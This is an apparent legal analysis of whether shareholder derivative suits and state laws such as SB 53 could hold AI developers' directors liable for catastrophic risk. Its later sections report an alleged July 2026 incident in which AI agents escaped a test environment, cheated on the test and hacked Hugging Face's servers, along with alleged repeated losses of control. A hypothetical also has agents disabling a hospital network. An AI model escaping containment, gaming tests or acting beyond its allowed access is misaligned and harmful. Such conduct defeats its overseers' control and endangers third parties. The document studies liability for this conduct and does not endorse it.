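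After the Blue Bell ruling, directors cannot safely avoid such advice. Officers are exposed too, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. That duty would apply to an AI developer's head of safety. According to the Stanford post, nobody has yet brought an oversight claim over this kind of AI.

As in the AmerisourceBergen case, the directors' best defence would probably be that they relied on legal advice. Frameworks contain terms such as "adequate safeguards" and "significant uplift", which a company's lawyers can usually interpret to permit what the company wants to do.

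### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

A board can also change a framework it finds inconvenient. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did something like this in February 2026.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The revised policy added regular risk reports and a published roadmap for safety work.

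SB 53, which had been in force for nearly two months, permits such a change. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's approval, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons together, which would have satisfied this requirement if it applied.

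SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework may not have covered Anthropic's old pledge to pause. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking the pledge would therefore not have violated the duty unless the compliance framework contained the same pledge. This means a company can make more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy than in the framework the attorney general enforces. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so a company that secretly ignored its voluntary policy while claiming to follow it could still break the law.

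When AmerisourceBergen allegedly weakened its monitoring rules in 2015, a court could still compare them with an outside standard in the drug law. SB 53 has no outside standard for how strict a framework must be. It holds a company to its own rules, so conduct that would break those rules may be lawful if the company relaxes them first.

So a board could lawfully rewrite a commitment rather than break it, within limits. A new version cannot excuse an earlier violation, such as two weeks of internal use without a promised safeguard. A framework must also consist of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a document with no commitments might not count as one. If a board changes a rule on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the change four weeks later, within the 30 days allowed, the attorney general could still argue that the published version was binding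 on Tuesday. The text does not settle this, and no court has ruled on it.

A shareholder could also claim that rewriting the safety policy was itself a breach of the directors' duties, but this would repeat ClientEarth's case on a different subject. Dropping a pledge to pause because competitors will not pause is a lawful strategic choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but the test for such companies is lenient, and an informed board with a reason like Anthropic's would probably pass it. Anthropic also signed the EU's Code in 2025, and amending its own policy did not release it from the Code's promise to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

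The duty to comply may also make frameworks weaker. A promise is more valuable if the attorney general can enforce it, but it is also riskier to make, so lawyers will advise companies to promise less. However, a company that weakens its framework under SB 53 must publicly disclose the change and give reasons, so employees, customers and regulators can object. Company law would have imposed no comparable requirement on Shell if it had changed its net-zero target, although its investors would certainly have noticed.

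### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what it called superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists its main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

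A company that ignored the accord would not be breaking the law, so its directors could not face a Massey claim for that. The accord is weaker than SB 53 in this respect. But if a large developer wrote the accord's terms into its framework, state law would require it to comply with them until it changed the framework.

The accord could still help shareholders indirectly. A board committee that receives an auditor's reports will know much more than AmerisourceBergen's audit committee did, and shareholders could ask for its minutes. The accord might also serve as one of the non-binding standards that, on Harvard's reading of the SolarWinds ruling, help make a lawful risk mission critical. A director who agreed to set up a committee on catastrophic risk and then never convened it would struggle to claim that the board had made an effort. But the committee could equally become the directors'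 defence, as Boeing's safety committee did.

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace the state laws that all of this depends on. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, the attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

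For a shareholder, the important question would be whether a federal law kept a developer's duty to comply with its own framework. A law that only required developers to publish a framework would return the framework to the legal status of Shell's climate target, though any rule against false statements would still apply.

*The Frontier Act*, in the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, is stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. The bill has no such condition, so directors could learn of a reportable loss of control before anyone was hurt.

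Other proposals would limit the danger directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, and finds interest in both parties. A director who knowingly had a company defy such a ban would be breaking a law about the danger itself. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 under a Republican president, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

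## The argument from these suits to catastrophic AI risk

Neither ClientEarth nor AmerisourceBergen's shareholders sued over artificial intelligence, so anyone who cites their cases against an AI developer's directors is arguing by analogy. The argument needs five premises:

1. A shareholder exists who is able and willing to sue.
2. The danger to the public counts as a loss to the company.
3. The board breaches a duty by accepting the danger.
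4. The shareholder can obtain evidence of the breach.
5. A court can grant a remedy in time.

If any of them is false, the suit fails. ClientEarth failed on the breach, the evidence and the remedy, and the judge also doubted its motive. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders alleged enough about the breach to get past a motion to dismiss, then settled for money long after the deaths.

### Finding a plaintiff

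ClientEarth's tiny stake counted against it, whereas the AmerisourceBergen plaintiffs were long-term shareholders who wanted to recover money for the company, which is the motive courts expect.

An AI developer's shareholders may not want to sue. They gain if the developer's risk-taking succeeds, and at a private developer they are mostly investors who chose to back the product and employees who would risk their jobs by suing. This is becoming less true as developers go public. The CLS Blue Sky Blog lists a *Financial Times* headline of 18 November 2026 reporting that Anthropic had priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. Pension funds like those that sued AmerisourceBergen can now own the stock. A shareholder of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its balancing duty with a $2 million stake, which is about 24,000 shares at that price. An oversight claim has no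 minimum stake.

Delaware requires shareholders to have owned stock at the time of the conduct they challenge, so someone who bought at the offering cannot sue over Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Lawyers who work for a share of the recovery also tend to bring suits after a large loss, so a plaintiff is much easier to find after an accident than before one.

### Turning public danger into company loss

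In both suits, the danger to the public mattered in court because it could cost the company money. That connection weakens for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm the public suffers. The most extreme catastrophes might also leave no court to hear the claim.

Shareholders can reply that they don't have to wait for a catastrophe to sue. An AI system that does limited damage can still leave its developer with fines, fewer customers and months of delay, and directors who ignored the warnings would have to answer for those losses. The risk that the company will be destroyed is also a loss to the company. These arguments are enough to support some suits, but they don't make a court count the harm to outsiders, so directors can still argue that the risk was worth taking for the company.

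### Finding a breach

Training a dangerous model is lawful in most circumstances, and an AI board that weighs the danger against the benefits is doing what Shell's board did. A shareholder would therefore have the strongest case if the board knowingly let the company break a safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, because that would be a violation of law like the one alleged against AmerisourceBergen.

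Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at an investment bank, goes further and argues that deciding to build or deploy an AI system is enough to trigger directors' duty of oversight. He thinks directors must make a good-faith effort to design and supervise a process for monitoring the system, but don't need to understand how the AI works. He also expects courts to judge companies against the voluntary risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though he concedes that few decisions have cited it so far.

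Meson writes mainly about companies that use AI for tasks such as lending and hiring, where plenty of existing law applies. If judges extended his view to frontier developers, a board with no process for hearing about catastrophic risk would be exposed to liability. A board with a good process would be protected even if it approved a very dangerous model, because the duty he describes concerns supervision, not the amount of risk.

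### Getting the evidence

AmerisourceBergen's shareholders had the internal records that ClientEarth lacked, but Delaware's 2025 amendments make it harder for shareholders to build such a case. At an AI developer, the most revealing documents are probably test results and messages between researchers. Shareholders usually cannot inspect these, and they may never have reached a director.

On the other hand, SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, which should leave a record of what they were told, and AI developers publish far more about the hazards of their products than drug wholesalers did. The post from Stanford Law School argues that a record would be especially damaging if it showed that advisers told the directors a design would make a system impossible to monitor, and that the directors went ahead without adequate controls. It also argues that because monitoring is expensive,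 a company that goes without it has usually made a deliberate choice. A deliberate choice makes bad faith easier to allege, but how much to spend on monitoring is also an ordinary business decision, and the post accepts that courts defer to boards on which controls to adopt.

The same post warns that a system able to rewrite itself can overwrite the logs needed to explain its behaviour. Managers would then have nothing to report to the board, and shareholders would have no evidence to find.

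### Getting a remedy in time

Trower thought the order ClientEarth sought was too vague to enforce. AmerisourceBergen's insurers paid in 2025, eighteen years after the Drug Enforcement Administration suspended one of the company's licences. If courts will not tell a company how to act before harm occurs and can only award money afterwards, a derivative claim does little about an irreversible disaster.

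An order against a single act, such as starting one named training run, would be precise enough to enforce. Settlements can also change how a board works. To settle an earlier derivative suit over antitrust problems, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to set up a board committee on risk and compliance. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in court papers that the committee would help directors respond to future red flags (Alphabet, 2025).

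Alphabet also promised to spend at least $500 million on compliance. According to a hearing transcript that Alphabet (2025) published, the judge asked how much the company was already spending and understood the answer to be that this was very hard to calculate, which "set off a lot of alarm bells". Without that figure, nobody could tell whether the promise would increase its spending. An AI developer's promise to spend more on safety would raise the same question.

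### What the cases count for as authority

As a first-instance ruling, Trower's judgment does not strictly bind even other High Court judges, and it has less force in Delaware, where most leading AI developers are incorporated. He was deciding only whether ClientEarth had enough evidence to continue, not whether Shell's strategy was sound or whether any shareholder could ever win a claim of this kind. Newey's refusal of permission to appeal normally has no force as precedent. Still, Trower's main point, that directors and not judges balance competing risks, follows older authority, and another English judge would probably repeat it in an AI case.

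The AmerisourceBergen decision carries more weight because it comes from Delaware's highest court. It binds the Court of Chancery, and federal judges in California normally apply Delaware law to the duties of a Delaware company's directors. But the court decided only that the complaint was good enough to proceed, and it endorsed the Massey principle in a footnote. The decision shows that a complaint should identify a law and allege that repeated warnings reached the board and that the board did not respond. It does not establish that directors who ignore such warnings are liable, because nobody proved that AmerisourceBergen's directors had done so.

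The Stanford post mentions an earlier oversight claim against the same company's directors, over the illegal repackaging of cancer drugs. The Court of Chancery allowed that claim to go forward too, in 2020. Both suits concerned violations of law.

The $111.25 million settlement binds only its parties. For lawyers and insurers, it is mainly evidence that such suits can be worth a lot of money.

### A suit to stop a training run

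Suppose a publicly traded Delaware company plans to spend $10 billion training a new model. Its safety staff report to the board that there is a 2% chance the model will escape control and kill a great many people. The directors spend two days on the report and consult an outside expert, who puts the chance at 0.01%. They approve the run. An employee leaks the report, and a pension fund that has owned the stock for years asks a court to stop the training.

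The fund is a good plaintiff, and the leak gives it better evidence than ClientEarth had. The proposed order is precise, since a judge could check whether the computers were running. The fund could also argue that money would not help a company the model had destroyed.

The fund would probably still lose, because it cannot show a breach. No law forbids the run, and the directors considered the staff's warning and preferred another expert's opinion. The fund could argue that they were careless, and a charter clause waiving damages would not by itself prevent an injunction. But the fund would still have to ask the board to sue first, and a court would respect a refusal. Even if the suit got past that point, a judge would not halt the run before trial unless the fund showed that it would probably win.

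The fund's case would be slightly stronger if the company were in England, because the staff report is the kind of expert evidence that Trower said ClientEarth lacked, and carelessness is a ground for suing there. The fund would still have to explain why no reasonable board could have preferred the outside expert's view or thought the model's benefits worth the risk.

The case is different if the company has promised in its safety framework not to train a model that its own staff rate above a 1% risk, and the directors approve the run after the company's lawyers tell them it would break that promise. If SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework, the directors have knowingly approved a violation of law and face a real likelihood of liability, so the fund need not ask them before suing. A court could order the company to keep its promise without having to choose a safety policy itself.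 The directors could avoid this by amending the framework before the run begins, which SB 53 permits.

### A suit after a penalty

Suppose instead that a large developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every new model before staff use it internally. Over eighteen months the directors receive six quarterly summaries of employees' reports, and four of the summaries describe teams skipping the test. The minutes record no questions. Agents running on an untested model then break into a hospital network and shut it down for a week. California's attorney general wins a $1 million penalty for the breach of the framework, and settlements and lost contracts cost the company another $900 million.

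This closely resembles the AmerisourceBergen complaint. There is a statute, the warnings reached the directors, and nothing in the minutes suggests they responded. The shareholders could get the minutes and summaries through a records request without relying on a leak. The penalty would not prove that the directors knew of the violation, but Traynor accepted that a regulator's action can support that inference.

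The directors would have several defenses. The Duke Energy and second Boeing rulings suggest that the suit would fail if the minutes had recorded a plan to restore the tests, even a slow one. The company's lawyers may have advised that a colleague from another department counted as an outside tester. The shareholders would also have to connect the skipped tests to the break-in, since a test might not have caught the problem. If they could not, the loss would be $1 million, too little to justify years of a lawyer's work.

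If everything went well, the shareholders might recover roughly 1.7% to 9.5% of related payments, as in the six settlements described earlier. On $900 million, that is about $15 million to $86 million, probably paid by insurers and well after the hospital had reopened. The company might also agree to a safety committee.

The suit depends on the company surviving. If the agents had caused a disaster that bankrupted it, the claim against the directors would normally pass to a bankruptcy trustee, who would pursue it for the creditors. So the suit fits accidents that are expensive but don't bankrupt the company.

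### Derivative suits over AI so far

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. That still appears true at the end of November. However, shareholders have begun filing derivative suits connected with AI, mainly in federal courts in California, and the best documented is against Alphabet.

*Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that shareholder Phil Rosen filed a complaint on 11 November against Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and ten others. He alleges that they followed "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI on copyrighted works and recorded voices without permission. He also alleges that the board ignored red flags and brought on a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, 2026). Rosen wants damages, the return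 of executives' pay and changes to the board's oversight of copyright and privacy compliance. Alphabet has not yet responded, and no court has tested the allegations.

The complaint follows the theory that worked against AmerisourceBergen, and the warnings it cites are lawsuits by authors and artists. It is weakest on knowledge, because the legality of training on copyrighted work was in dispute for much of the period it covers, so a director could honestly have believed that Google was complying with the law.

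Rosen makes a more original argument about how the company lost money. Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back its shares between April 2023 and November 2025, and he says it overpaid because investors did not know about the legal risk. Shareholders could try the same argument about a concealed safety problem, which would let them claim a loss to the company before anyone outside it was hurt. But the argument works only if the company hid the danger, and AI developers have spoken publicly about the dangers of their technology for years.

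Apple's directors face a similar claim over copyrighted training material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. The suits against Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, concern export controls. Prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia, directed by Super Micro's co-founder and another man, bought $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers, Reuters reported. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. Its share price fell by over 33% on news of the indictment, according to a complaint quoted in The D&O Diary (2026).

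Three public pension funds then sued Super Micro's leaders, claiming that a board of loyalists overlooked a "staggering" number of red flags (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro’s AI Smuggling Scandal Spurs Pension Fund Lawsuit*, 2026). In October another shareholder brought a derivative suit accusing directors and officers of enabling the scheme (Lotshaw, 2026). These cases are closer to AmerisourceBergen than Rosen's case is, because the underlying conduct, if proved, is plainly illegal. A derivative suit filed against Nvidia's leaders on 18 November also concerns a firm under government investigation, but its main allegation is misleading statements to investors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026).

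These suits concern copying, privacy, exports and disclosure, not catastrophic risk. In each of these areas, a shareholder can name a law that the company allegedly broke.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* describes several hundred agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

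Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead. Others went to court:

| Who sued | When | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit | 29 September | An order that OpenAI not let its technology enter other people's computers without permission |
| Four non-profit groups, against five AI developers | 12 November | An order against further development of the most advanced models |
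| California's attorney general, against OpenAI | 16 November | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and the surrender of profits |

Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. In September the state asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that the request was still pending. Eight other states sued in October and want an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values.

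None of these is a derivative claim, and no shareholder appears to have sued OpenAI's directors over the break-in. Few people could, because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. The plaintiffs who did sue do not need to own stock, show a loss to OpenAI or overcome the business judgment rule. The non-profits' suit against five developers has the same aim as the hypothetical suit over the training run, and avoids the point on which that one would fail. But a ban on developing advanced models is hard to define, and the suit relies partly on public nuisance law, under which opioid plaintiffs have done badly in West Virginia and Maryland.

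An OpenAI shareholder suing the company's directors would have some of the same kinds of support for a suit that AmerisourceBergen's shareholders had. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing in at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. But these allegations are about the company, and a shareholder would have to show which incidents the directors heard about and when.

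The first non-profit's case could matter most to shareholders. It relies on a California law against entering computers without permission, and the non-profit's founder argues that the law should still apply when an AI system does the hacking. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If a court agreed with the non-profit, directors who did nothing despite knowing that the company's AI agents kept breaking into other people's systems could be knowingly tolerating illegal conduct. If the law covers only break-ins that a person intended, the incidents look more like a dangerous but lawful side effect of research.

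The company's loss is uncertain. California can seek $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The penalties would total $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but it might count them differently, and the profits the state wants could be far larger. The state also wants monitoring systems and secure test environments, which a judge could supervise more easily than a climate strategy.

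OpenAI's response since July would help its directors. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Boeing's directors won their second case with a similar record. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted documents. A shareholder with only a records request would probably get even less, at least until the state's lawsuit makes documents public.

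### Where AI differs from oil and opioids

Experts agree much less about the risk of catastrophe from AI than about climate change. Shell's directors could dispute only how to respond to the danger, whereas AI directors could also point to serious disagreement about whether a catastrophe is likely. That disagreement would help them defend against any claim that their decision was unreasonable. It would not help against a claim that they knowingly broke a legally binding promise, because a court can decide whether the company ran a promised test without deciding how dangerous the model was.

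AI also has little history of losses, whereas AmerisourceBergen's shareholders could point to years of settlements and overdose deaths. Zurn's Boeing ruling requires a red flag to resemble what later went wrong, and no past AI accident closely resembles a catastrophe. That favours directors for now, but every escape like the one in July makes the next harder to call unforeseeable, so their advantage should shrink if incidents continue.

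When harm could be irreversible, a plaintiff has a good reason to seek a court order before it happens, since damages could not repair it. But the possibility of such harm doesn't help to prove a breach, because neither English nor Delaware courts defer less to a board when the danger is greater. Suing afterwards would also achieve much less. On balance, irreversibility favours the directors in a derivative claim, though it is a strong argument for laws that apply before harm occurs.

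AI companies have also described extreme risks in public, often in stronger terms than Shell used about the climate. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company's statement that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" if safeguards are poor. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the non-profits' suit cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance of disastrous outcomes from AI at 25%.

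Statements like these would make it hard for directors to claim that they had never heard of the danger, which would help a shareholder who can also point to a broken law. If no law was broken, the statements may help the defence. Trower took Shell's climate targets as evidence that its directors had considered the problem, and an AI board could use its own warnings in the same way. Directors can also know that a product is dangerous without knowing that it is illegal. And a company that has told investors about a risk of catastrophe can more easily argue that they accepted it when they bought the shares.
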